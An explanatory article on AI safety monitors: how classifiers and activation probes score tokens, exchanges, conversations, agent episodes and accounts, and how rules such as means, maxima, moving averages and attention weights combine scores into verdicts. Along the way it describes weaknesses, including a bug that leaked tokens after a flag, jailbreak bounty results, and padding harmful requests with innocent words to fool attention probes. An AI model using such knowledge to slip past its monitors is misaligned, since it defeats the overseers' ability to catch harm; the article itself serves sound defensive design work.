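# From token and step scores to one verdict: how AI safety monitors are trained and how their scores are combined

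## What a monitor scores and what it has to decide

A safety monitor scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions for harm while the system is in use. Most monitors today watch large language models, which power both chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and AI agents, which take many actions in a row to carry out tasks such as writing software. A monitor usually produces many scores, one for each fragment of a reply as it appears or one for each action an agent takes. The operator, however, has to make a single decision, such as whether to stop the reply or suspend the account. The formula that combines the scores into one verdict is called the aggregation rule.

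To judge an aggregation rule, we first have to settle the decision unit, which is what the verdict applies to. It may be a single position in a reply, an exchange, a conversation, an agent's whole run or an account. The unit determines which actions the operator can take and how to count errors. It also affects what "harmful" means in the training data and how much text the classifier needs as input.

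### From tokens to a threshold

A language model generates text one token at a time, basing each token on all the tokens before it. A token is a short word or a piece of a word. An exchange is one user message, the context before it, and the model's reply. A conversation is all the exchanges in one session.

A classifier takes some of these tokens as input and returns a logit, a raw score *z* that can be any positive or negative number. The sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability:

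$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a logit of 2 to about 88% and a logit of −3 to about 5%. The operator picks a threshold, which need not be 50%, and acts on scores above it. If half of the training examples were harmful but only one real request in a thousand is, a score of 90% does not mean a 90% chance that the request is harmful. It is safer to treat the scores as a ranking and set the threshold according to the errors it causes.

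A common kind of monitor is a fine-tuned classifier, a language model trained further on labelled examples to return a harm score. It is often smaller than the model it guards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors of this kind built at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models wrote much of the training data, using a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier screened the user's request and another scored the reply. The reply classifier returned a new score at every token, each time using the text so far to predict whether the complete reply would be harmful.

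An activation probe is far smaller. While a language model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers at each of its layers, its internal activations. A probe takes these as input. In the simplest version, the linear probe, it multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b$$

Here ψ_t stands for the activations at token *t*, *W* for the weights and *b* for a learned constant. The guarded model has to compute the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, points out. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the successor to Anthropic's earlier system, reports that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running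 a separate model of 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. However, only someone who runs the guarded model can access its activations.

Chatbots show a reply while the model is still generating it, so the operator has to choose when to check it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents an openly available monitor for model replies, describes the options. If the classifier waits for the end, the user may already have read the harmful part. If the operator holds the whole reply back until the check is complete, the user has to wait. A streaming classifier avoids both problems by giving a new score as each token, or each small batch of tokens, appears, so the operator can halt the reply partway. However, it has to judge unfinished text, and a halt is final because the model generates no later tokens whose scores could reverse the decision.

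### Error rates and their units

The true positive rate is the share of harmful units that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless units that it flags. Lowering the threshold never lowers either rate, so choosing a threshold means balancing missed harm against false alarms.

Because harm is rare in ordinary traffic, even a low false positive rate can produce more false flags than true ones. For example, if 1,000 of one million exchanges are harmful, a monitor with a per-exchange true positive rate of 90% and false positive rate of 0.1% flags 900 harmful exchanges and 999 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 47%.

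Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version of their system on a month of live Claude traffic without letting it act, and found that it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Almost all of that traffic was presumably harmless, so the figure is close to a false positive rate per exchange. If each harmless exchange carried an independent 0.05% risk of a flag, a conversation of 20 exchanges would carry a 1% risk, and an account with 1,000 exchanges a 39% risk. Real flags cluster on people who keep returning to the same sensitive subject, so the true share of accounts with at least one false flag should be lower, though how much lower depends on the traffic. An operator who suspended accounts at the first flag would still have a very different error rate from the 0.05% in the paper.

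Published figures use different units, so they are easy to compare wrongly. Anthropic said, according to CMOtech UK, that its Claude Fable 5 model handed requests over to an older model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Although 5% is a hundred times 0.05%, the two rates are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many exchanges. Under the same artificial assumption of independence, 5% of 20-exchange sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of exchanges. The safeguards on Fable 5 also cover more subjects, and the session figure includes justified handovers as well as mistaken ones.

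### Units and the actions they serve

| Decision unit | Typical action | What a false flag costs |
|---|---|---|
| Token position | Stop the stream | A reply breaks off in the middle |
| Exchange | Refuse, hand over to another model, or escalate to a second classifier | One answer is missing, weaker or later |
| Conversation | Keep the session on another model, or send it to human reviewers | The rest of the session suffers, or a stranger reads it |
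| Episode | Pause the agent and call a person | Hours of work may stall |
| Account | Suspend access | A user, or a whole organisation, loses the service |

At each token, a monitor only has to decide whether to stop the stream. That decision helps only if the software carries it out in time. Sharma and colleagues invited outside testers to look for ways past their classifiers, and one report at first looked like a complete break of the system. The investigators traced it to an implementation error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the reply.

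A monitor's verdict on an exchange can lead to a refusal or a switch to another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes both. A refusal can arrive before any output or partway through a reply, and developers should discard any partial text. If they have enabled retries, the system sends the declined request to another model that Anthropic recommends for that category of harm. An operator can also escalate the exchange to a more expensive classifier. A mistaken flag at the first stage then does much less harm, because the user may never notice it.

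A verdict on a single exchange can trigger an action that affects the rest of the conversation. For about an hour after a conversation falls back to another model, Anthropic sends later requests directly to that model if they allow fallback. The stated reason is to avoid paying for attempts that the classifier would predictably decline again. One false flag in the second exchange can therefore affect every exchange after it, so a threshold that seems reasonable for a single refusal may be too low for an action that lasts an hour.

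Other harms are visible only in the conversation as a whole. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, but the whole conversation can. Conversations are also the natural unit for human review. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, staff investigate a limited number of serious cases in depth, and the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. Its criteria allow for a user who never mentions the target, means and timing of planned violence.

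For agents, the corresponding unit is the episode, one complete run on a task. Each step in an episode is one action or one unit of reasoning. Deleting a directory may be routine housekeeping in one task and sabotage in another, so a single step often doesn't provide enough information for a verdict. When OpenAI's staff use Astra with tools, a monitor checks the full sequence of steps, including the model's written reasoning, and alerts people who can stop the work. Timing is a bigger problem for agents than for text, because a chatbot's operator can hold back words it has not yet shown, but a verdict at the end of an episode comes after the agent has acted.

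Accounts are the largest unit. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for business customers, the company may temporarily withdraw access to certain models when suspicious activity exceeds set thresholds. If the customer sends a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI may suspend only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Without these identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access because of one person's conduct. OpenAI may also block individual requests from customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, sometimes while a response is streaming, presumably because it has less stored material to review afterwards.

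An invented example shows how the same scores can be right for one unit and wrong for another. A user asks a chatbot five questions in one session: when a certain clinic closes, which bus stops outside it, how to find a car's owner from the number plate, whether one phone can show the location of another, and how quickly the police respond in that district. A classifier that scores each exchange separately returns logits of −2.0, −2.4, −0.9, −0.6 and −1.3, all below its threshold of 0, so it flags nothing.

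This verdict is correct for each exchange, since many people have ordinary reasons to ask any one of these questions. But it is probably a miss for the conversation as a whole, because the five questions together suggest that someone is planning to follow a particular person. Lowering the exchange threshold to −1 would not fix this, because the system would then refuse the third and fourth questions for everyone, including a driver whose parked car someone has just hit. A separate rule for conversations could use the same five scores differently. If ordinary exchanges on this service score around −6, five scores above −3 in one session are unusual enough to justify human review, and the system need not refuse anything.

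### What the label means

Training or testing a classifier requires examples labeled as harmful or harmless. "Harmful" can mean that the user intends harm, that the user tried to get forbidden help (whether or not the model gave it), or that the model delivered harmful content.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how much two of these meanings can differ. They had seven open-weight models answer the same set of about 6,000 prompts from four public collections, which gave 41,944 pairs of prompt and reply. The collections had already labelled each prompt as malicious or benign. A language model judge then labelled each pair by whether the reply complied with a malicious intent. The two labels agreed on only 50.46% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and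 1 is perfect, was 0.06.

Most of the gap came from safe replies to prompts labeled malicious. About 53% of the prompts had that label, but only 3.66% of the pairs contained a harmful reply. Whether a reply was harmful also depended heavily on the model. At least one model gave a harmful reply to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18 of them. The prompt's label alone therefore cannot predict whether a given model's reply will be harmful.

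The 50% figure somewhat overstates the role of the models' refusals, because "malicious" meant different things in different collections. One contained plainly harmful instructions. Two others labelled prompt injections, which are texts that try to override an AI system's instructions and can succeed without producing dangerous information. The prompts were also single messages, and the models were small by current standards, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Even labelling delivered harm took a lot of judgement. Two people checked 1,050 of the pairs for Mishra and colleagues and agreed on 93% of them, but one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103.

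What the label should mean depends on the action. The decision to stop a stream depends on what the reply contains or is about to contain. A refusal before any output has to be based on the attempt, since there is no content yet. For decisions about an account, attempts count even when they fail. If someone asks forty times for help with a weapon and is refused every time, only a label for attempts would put those forty requests on the account's record.

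Operators sometimes define the label more broadly than any of these. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the safeguards cover a large fraction of biology questions that the company considers dual-use, meaning that both legitimate researchers and attackers might ask them. For that reason, Anthropic does not recommend the model for professional biology research. If a pharmacologist's question about toxicity triggers the classifier, the flag is a false positive by any ordinary standard, but it is correct under a label that covers the whole dual-use area. A false positive rate therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know the labelling rule.

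The harm a reply does is also a matter of degree. To decide whether a tester had got past their classifiers, Sharma and colleagues compared the reply with what an unguarded model would have written. A language model listed the key information for each forbidden question, a second step scored the reply against that list, and the reply counted as harmful if it earned at least half of the unguarded model's score. This method separates vague answers from detailed ones, but imperfectly. The team found that very long replies could gain points through length alone, and judged many of the high-scoring ones much less useful than their scores indicated.

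Token labels are also ambiguous, because a label can mean either that harm has already begun or that the finished reply will be harmful. *Run One, Get Two* (2026), which describes a streaming monitor for models that people run on their own computers, uses the first meaning and labels each position 0 until the unsafe content starts and 1 from there on. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of monitors from Alibaba, similarly labels the first unsafe token and everything after it as harmful. The reply classifier of Sharma and colleagues uses the second meaning and tries to predict the label of the whole sequence from every prefix. If the harm in a 400-token reply begins at token 300, a logit of −4 at token 100 is correct under the first meaning but a serious error under the second.

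### How much the classifier should see

A classifier can receive the reply alone, the reply with the request, or the whole conversation with any files and search results the model has used. An experiment by Mishra and colleagues gives some idea of how much the reply helps. They fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with replies, then tested them with and without the reply. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a classifier finds harmful cases without flagging harmless ones across all thresholds. On their data, a random classifier would score about 0.04 and a perfect one 1. The best classifier, built on Meta's Llama Guard 3, scored 0.885 with the reply and 0.052 without it. The other four scored between 0.65 and 0.71 with the reply and between 0.38 and 0.51 without it. The test put the prompt-only condition at a disadvantage because every classifier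 had learned from examples that included a reply. A classifier trained on prompts alone might have done better.

A classifier that is given the reply may not use it. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that in typical collections of replies, nearly every harmful reply is harmful from its first token. A classifier can therefore score well in tests by judging the request and ignoring the reply. In use, it will fail on replies that start harmlessly and become harmful later, the one case that a streaming monitor exists to catch.

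Anthropic's older design included a classifier that received the reply without the request. Some replies look harmless on their own but are harmful as answers to a particular question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier, which scores the request and then keeps scoring the reply with the request as context. They compared the systems by red-teaming, offering testers bounties of up to tens of thousands of dollars for attacks that obtained detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

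Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the older system over 695,000 queries, or 0.0187 per thousand. In the exchange-classifier system they found 2 over 226,000 queries, or 0.0089 per thousand. On these counts the older system's rate was about 2.1 times as high, though the paper gives the factor as 2.2. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, states that the change cut successful jailbreaking attempts (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) by more than half. However, the rates above measure distinct serious vulnerabilities per query, not the share of attempts that succeed.

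Fifteen events is a small sample. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and they found two. If both systems were equally robust and queries were independent, there would be about a one in four chance of a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier. Queries are not independent, since one skilled tester may submit thousands while refining a single idea, so the real uncertainty is larger.

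The two systems also differed in more than whether the classifier saw the request. The older system used a small internal model to score replies. The newer one used a larger model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, and cost about 50% more to run. Some of the gain may come from the larger classifier rather than its access to the request. Testing an output-only classifier of the same size would have separated these explanations, but the paper reports no such test. The older system also guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the newer one guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

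Other results in the paper also favor the exchange classifier, but they don't resolve these doubts. Four attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions, and testers reported that these took 27 hours on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. The extra robustness didn't come from refusing more. Both systems had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and in their first week on live traffic the older system refused 0.073% of queries and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. It is reasonable to believe that scoring the reply together with the request helps, but a builder can't tell from this experiment how much.

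Giving a monitor more context causes problems besides added computing time. The checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so material that the user never typed can trigger a block. If a user switches back to Fable 5 after a handover, the classifier may flag the latest exchange because the original request is still part of the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing that earlier message before retrying. Long inputs are also difficult to classify. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that probes trained on short texts failed to generalise to long ones.

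## Rules for combining many scores into one

A streaming classifier gives a 400-token reply 400 logits, and the aggregation rule has to turn them into one number that the operator can compare with a threshold. Rules differ most in how they handle a single high score in harmless text and a short harmful passage in a long harmless text. Three invented sequences of logits show both cases:

- Sequence A: −4, −4, −4, 5, −4, −4, −4, −4
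- Sequence B: −4, −4, −4, 2, 2, 2, 2, −4
- Sequence C: sequence B followed by 92 more scores of −4

A comes from a harmless text in which one word triggers the classifier, as the name of a nerve agent might in a history essay. B contains sustained harm over four tokens, and C contains the same four tokens in a text of 100 tokens. A good rule should flag B and C but not A. The threshold is 0 throughout. In the formulas, *z*ₜ is the logit at position *t*, *T* is the number of positions and *s* is the combined score.

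### The mean and the last position

The mean gives every position the same weight:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t$$

Averaging tends to cancel out chance errors at individual tokens, so the mean works well for properties that show throughout a text. To compute it, a streaming monitor only has to store a running sum and a count. The mean is −2.9 for A, −1 for B and −3.8 for C, so it flags none of them. That is correct for A, where the spike is a false alarm, but it misses the harm in B and C. The scores of the four harmful tokens add up to 8, which outweighs one harmless token at −4 but not two.

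This dilution also occurs in practice. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts to detect requests for help with biological weapons. The probe that used the mean did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which cost about 0.6% as much to run as the largest model. They attribute this to long inputs, where the dangerous content may be only a tiny fraction of the text.

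The simplest alternative is to use only the score at the last position:

$$s = z_T$$

This rule uses only the last token's score, so the monitor doesn't need to store earlier scores. The activations at the last token depend on all the earlier tokens, so they could in principle contain information about the whole text. However, those at a closing full stop may contain little about a passage many sentences earlier. All three sequences end in −4, so the rule flags none of them.

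Cunningham, Peng and colleagues made the last position more informative by ending the prompt with a question asking whether the input contained harmful biological information. A probe on the final token of that question did about as well as their best probe without it. It performed between two separate classifiers that used about 2% and 9% as much compute as the largest model. But the guarded model has to process the extra tokens, and a streaming monitor would have to repeat the question for each new verdict.

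### The maximum and its smoothed versions

The maximum takes the highest score anywhere in the text:

$$s = \max_{t} z_t$$

Harmless text can't dilute it, so B and C both score 2. But A scores 5, and the rule flags all three. Each additional token also adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose each harmless token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold. A harmless text of 1,000 tokens then has a 1% chance of being flagged, and one of 100,000 tokens has a 63% chance.

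One remedy is to average the *K* highest scores. With *K* = 4, A scores −1.75 while B and C score 2, which gives the right verdicts. But the result depends on *K*. With *K* = 2, A scores 0.5 and the rule wrongly flags it. With *K* = 8, B and C score −1 and the rule misses them, because the harm lasts only four tokens. The monitor also has to store *K* numbers. The rule ignores where the high scores are, so four sensitive words scattered through a long document count as much as four in a row.

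The maximum of rolling means requires the high scores to be close together. It averages the last *M* logits at each position and takes the highest average:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}, \qquad s = \max_{t \ge M} \bar{z}_t$$

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used this rule with a window of 40 tokens. The inner average is the sliding window mean (SWiM), which Cunningham and colleagues used with *M* = 16 to train the probe in Anthropic's newer system. They wanted a flag to require consistent evidence over consecutive tokens, so that one spurious activation could not cause a whole exchange to be flagged.

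With a window of four, the highest average in A is −1.75 and the highest in B and C is 2, so the rule flags only B and C. The smoothing delays the flag. In B, the average first rises above 0 at position 6, the third harmful token, when the window holds −4, 2, 2 and 2. A window much longer than the harm misses it. For example, a window of eight gives −1 for B. A builder must also decide what to do before the first window is full. Cunningham and colleagues left those early positions out of their training loss, except in texts shorter than the window, where they averaged the available tokens.

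*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas in a training loss. It averages the eight highest window means, with 16 tokens per window, so that a harmful verdict would require high scores in several windows. But neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so a single spike raises the means of 16 windows. If the scores around the spike are level, the eight highest means all include it and are equal, so their average equals the highest window mean. In that case, the protection against a lone spike comes only from the length of the windows, not from averaging eight of them.

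The exponential moving average (EMA) smooths the scores without a window. At each token it mixes the new logit with the previous average:

$$e_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1}, \qquad s = \max_t e_t$$

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller weight means more smoothing. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used the maximum of an EMA with a weight of 0.5 and a starting value of 0. On sequence A, these settings give −2, −3, −3.5 and then 0.75 at the spike, so the rule flags A. In B and C, the EMA peaks at 1.66. A weight of 0.5 is too high for these sequences because the newest token makes up half the average.

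The EMA is convenient because it stores only one number, while a window stores the last *M* scores. Cunningham and colleagues gave this as their reason for using an EMA in deployment after training with a window. The EMA saves programming effort more than memory, since 16 scores take only 64 bytes at 32-bit precision.

An EMA of logits that starts at 0 starts exactly on the threshold used here, because a logit of 0 means 50%. Any positive first score then triggers a flag, however small the weight, because there are no earlier scores to pull the average down. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging probabilities, for which 0 means certainly harmless. With probabilities, a single token can add at most the weight α to the average, so a weight well below 0.5 prevents one spike from pushing a low average above 50%. At a weight of 0.5, A still reaches 50.5%. *Building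 Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the same rule as an EMA of the raw linear scores, where a large enough spike can cross the threshold at any weight. Before copying an EMA weight from a paper, it therefore helps to check which kind of score the paper averages and what value the average starts from.

### Matching an EMA to a window

To replace a window with an EMA, a builder needs a weight that gives a similar amount of smoothing. One way is to match the average lag, which is the weighted average of how many positions back the scores lie. A window of *M* scores weights lags from 0 to *M* − 1 equally, so its average lag is (*M* − 1)/2, or 7.5 positions for *M* = 16.

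An EMA gives a weight of α(1 − α)ᵏ to the score *k* positions back. Its average lag is therefore

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} k\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

Setting the two lags equal gives the conversion:

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} = \frac{M-1}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha = \frac{2}{M+1}$$

For a window of 16, the weight is 2/17, or about 0.12. A weight of 0.5 corresponds to a window of three tokens, and a weight of 0.1 to a window of 19. When the weight and window are matched by this formula, the two averages also reduce random noise equally, if the noise at each position is independent.

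The window of four that handled the example correctly corresponds to an EMA weight of 0.4. If this EMA starts at −4, a typical harmless score, it peaks at −0.4 on A and first rises above 0 in B at position 6, as the window did. If it starts at 0, it reaches 0.12 on A and wrongly flags A. This would not happen if the spike came later in the text, because the starting value's influence shrinks with every token.

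An EMA with the same average lag as a 16-token window reacts almost twice as strongly to a single token, because it gives the newest score a weight of 2/17 rather than 1/16. Against a background of −4, one spike has to exceed 60 to push the window above 0, but only 30 to push the EMA above 0. The EMA also flags sustained harm sooner. When logits of 2 follow a long harmless stretch, the EMA crosses the threshold at the ninth harmful token and the window at the eleventh. But about 13% of the EMA's weight is on older scores that the window has already dropped.

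When a system smooths its scores twice, the lags add up. The deployment formula from He and colleagues applies an EMA with a weight of 0.1 to means over 16 tokens. The means lag by an average of 7.5 positions and the EMA adds 9, for a total of 16.5, about the same as a single window of 34 tokens. A detector that used only the 16-token window would react about twice as fast.

### Softmax and attention weights

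A weighted average can emphasise suspicious positions without discarding the others. The softmax-weighted average derives the weights from the scores themselves:

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t z_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ determines how strongly high scores dominate. The result approaches the maximum as τ approaches 0 and the mean as τ grows. At τ = 1, the three sequences score 4.99, 1.99 and 1.66, so the rule flags all of them, as the maximum does. At τ = 5, the value McKenzie and colleagues used, the sequences score 0.17, 0.61 and −3.27, so the rule still flags the harmless spike in A but misses the real harm in C.

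A temperature of 7 would separate A from B but still miss C. At a temperature of 1, dilution still happens, but it takes more harmless tokens. In a text with 807 harmless tokens at −4, the four harmful ones would no longer lift the average above 0. A single temperature can't suit both a short message and a whole document.

The attention-weighted average learns the weights separately. One learned vector, the query, determines how much a position counts, and another, the value, determines how harmful it looks:

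$$s = \frac{\sum_{t} e^{q^{\top}\psi_t}\, v^{\top}\psi_t}{\sum_{t} e^{q^{\top}\psi_t}}$$

Here *q* is the query, *v* the value vector and ψₜ, as before, the activations at token *t*. A word can therefore have a high value score without determining the verdict. McKenzie and colleagues show a prompt in which "jammer" had the highest value score, but most of the attention weight fell on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes. An attacker could exploit this by surrounding a harmful request with innocent words.

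If the query gives each harmful token in the example 20 times the weight of a harmless one, B scores 1.7 but C scores −1.3. The harmful tokens in C would need more than 48 times the weight of harmless ones to reach the threshold. McKenzie and colleagues also tested their attention probe on hand-written prompts. The probe flagged a harmless message about leaving through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, but not the same message without the word "emergency". A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a travel itinerary.

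The monitor can update either average at each token without rereading the whole text. It keeps a running total of the weighted scores and another of the weights, then divides the first by the second. With several attention heads, each with its own query and value vector, it keeps two totals per head. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also applies attention weights inside a sliding window, by default with 10 heads and a width of 10 tokens, and takes the maximum over windows. A high score is then diluted only by the other scores in its window. But if the query gives the spike in A 20 times the weight of its neighbours, even a window of four scores 3.8, so the averaging barely lowers the spike.

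### Sums of maxima, noisy-OR and counts of hits

MultiMax, introduced in the same Google DeepMind paper, takes a separate maximum for each head and adds them up:

$$s = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{t}\, v_h^{\top} y_t$$

Here *y*ₜ is the activations after a small neural network transforms them, and *H* is the number of heads. The monitor stores one maximum per head. The rule is the ordinary maximum when there is one head, but with several it can combine evidence from different parts of the text. Suppose one head responds to toxic chemicals and another to crowded buildings, and both usually score −4. If a chemical scores 3 on the first head at token 50 and a stadium scores 2 on the second at token 9,000, the sum is 5 and the rule flags the text. This is useful if someone has split a plan across a long message. However, the rule would also flag a newspaper archive that contained the same two words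 by coincidence, and such coincidences are more common in longer texts.

Noisy-OR comes from probability theory. It treats each score as the probability of a separate harmful event and calculates the chance that at least one of them occurs:

$$P = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1 - \sigma(z_t)\bigr)$$

The monitor needs to store only the running product, but all three sequences score above 99%. More seriously, the rule will flag any harmless text if it is long enough. If every token has a logit of −4, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%, the combined probability exceeds 50% after 39 tokens and reaches 84% after 100.

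The noisy-OR formula is correct if the events are independent and the probabilities accurate. Token scores within one reply are far from independent, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context. Many streaming classifiers also estimate at every token whether the whole exchange is harmful, so combining 100 of their scores as though each concerned a separate event counts the same small doubt 100 times. Noisy-OR is more defensible for a handful of detectors that look for unrelated harms.

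Counting hits is simpler. A hit is a score above the threshold θ, and the rule flags a text once it has *k* of them:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[z_t > \theta] \ge k$$

The bold 1 equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. With *k* = 3, the rule flags B and C, which have four hits each, but not A, which has one. The monitor stores only the count. How far a score exceeds the threshold makes no difference, so an extreme spike is still one hit, but a score of 0.1 also counts as much as a score of 9.

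The total number of hits grows with the length of the text. If one harmless token in a thousand is a hit, independently of the others, a text of 100 tokens has about a 0.015% chance of three or more hits, but a text of 10,000 tokens has a 99.7% chance. Requiring *k* hits in a row largely removes this problem, though less so in real text, where false hits cluster around the same subject. The rule is brittle because the monitor resets its counter at every score below the threshold. A passage that scores 2, 2, −1, 2, 2, −1 never has three hits in a row, although its rolling mean over four scores reaches 1.25.

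### Scores that can only rise

The table applies the main rules to the example. The storage column assumes that the monitor stops the text at the first score above the threshold, so it doesn't need to store the highest score so far.

| Rule | A | B | C | Flags | Numbers stored | Can the score fall as text arrives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2.9 | −1 | −3.8 | None | 2 | Yes |
| Last position | −4 | −4 | −4 | None | 0 | Yes |
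| Maximum | 5 | 2 | 2 | A, B, C | 0 | No |
| Mean of the top 4 | −1.75 | 2 | 2 | B, C | 4 | No, after the first 4 tokens |
| Maximum of rolling means of 4 | −1.75 | 2 | 2 | B, C | 4 | No |
| Maximum of an EMA, weight 0.5, started at 0 | 0.75 | 1.66 | 1.66 | A, B, C | 1 | No |
| Softmax-weighted average, temperature 1 | 4.99 | 1.99 | 1.66 | A, B, C | 2 | Yes |
| Softmax-weighted average, temperature 5 | 0.17 | 0.61 | −3.27 | A, B | 2 | Yes |
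| Noisy-OR | 99.4% | 99.98% | Over 99.99% | A, B, C | 1 | No |
| 3 hits in total | 1 hit | 4 hits | 4 hits | B, C | 1 | No |
| 3 hits in a row | Longest run 1 | Longest run 4 | Longest run 4 | B, C | 1 | No, for the longest run |

MultiMax can only rise too, since it is a sum of maxima. Attention-weighted averages can fall, unless the rule takes their maximum over windows.

This difference matters when the operator can't take back a stop. If the monitor cuts off a reply the first time the running score crosses the threshold, the verdict depends on the maximum of the running score, whichever rule the builder chose to compute it. In Sequence C, for example, the softmax-weighted average of the complete text at a temperature of 5 is −3.27, which looks harmless. But the running average reaches 0.13 at position 5, so a streaming monitor would have stopped the text there.

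False alarms can appear in the same way. If the spike in A came first, the mean of the finished text would still be −2.9, but the running mean at the first token would be 5. The monitor would stop a harmless reply that the same rule would pass once it was complete. A builder who tests such a rule only on finished texts will therefore get the wrong error rates for streaming. The test has to replay each text token by token and record whether the score crossed the threshold at any point. Cunningham and colleagues judged the harmfulness of the complete reply but counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged the reply at any point during generation.

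If a score can only rise, checking it at the end of the text gives the same verdict as stopping when it first crosses the threshold, which makes testing simpler. However, later text can never correct an early mistake. For example, a reply may open with an alarming description of a gas and turn out to be a safety notice for a laboratory. If a human reviews the reply after it has finished, a rule that lets the score fall has the advantage of taking the ending into account.

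### Experiments that compare the rules

McKenzie and colleagues compared six of these rules: the mean, the maximum, the last position, the maximum of rolling means, the softmax-weighted average and the attention-weighted average. Their probes were meant to detect high-stakes interactions, in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, as with medical or investment advice. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote about 8,000 training texts and labelled them as high-stakes or low-stakes. The researchers discarded ambiguous cases, then trained linear probes with each rule on activations from one middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They trained each probe three times from different random starting points.

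The evaluation used six outside collections, including chatbot conversations, medical reports and social media posts. Their test portions contained 6,461 texts, half of them high-stakes. The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that the probe scores a random high-stakes text above a random low-stakes one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

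The attention-weighted average scored highest on the development data, with an average AUROC above 0.95, but it was only slightly ahead of the softmax-weighted average and the mean. On the test collections it scored 0.916, and the softmax-weighted average did slightly better. The last position consistently did poorly. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means were also weaker overall, although they nearly matched the leading rules on a set of conversations between doctors and patients. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes often depend on context from every token, which only the mean and the two weighted averages use.

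That explanation is plausible, but it limits how useful the ranking is to someone building a misuse monitor. A medical report is about medicine throughout, so averaging loses little. The texts were also short, with average lengths ranging from 23 tokens in one collection to 804 in another, and the shorter average is less than the rolling mean's 40-token window. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a probe is useful at a strict threshold. The best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes texts at a false positive rate of 1% per text.

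He and colleagues later tested several rules on the same six collections with smaller models. They used log-space AUROC, which gives most weight to low false positive rates and here covers rates from 0.1% to 10%. A perfect classifier scores 100% and a random one about 2%. Averaging their results over the six collections gives the following percentages:

| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
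|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 67.1 | 68.3 | 70.8 |
| Softmax-weighted average | 67.7 | 68.4 | 69.2 |
| Attention-weighted average | 69.7 | 69.6 | 72.3 |
| Maximum of rolling attention-weighted means | 62.8 | 60.1 | 68.4 |
| SWiM in training, EMA in use | 65.9 | 65.7 | 68.2 |
| Top 8 windows in training, EMA in use | 66.5 | 67.2 | 67.9 |

The attention-weighted average again has a small lead on all three models, so the earlier ranking doesn't depend on one model or on lenient thresholds. The comparison favours the first three rules, because they used the complete text while the windowed rules made predictions as the text streamed in. One collection also had only 86 texts, too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%.

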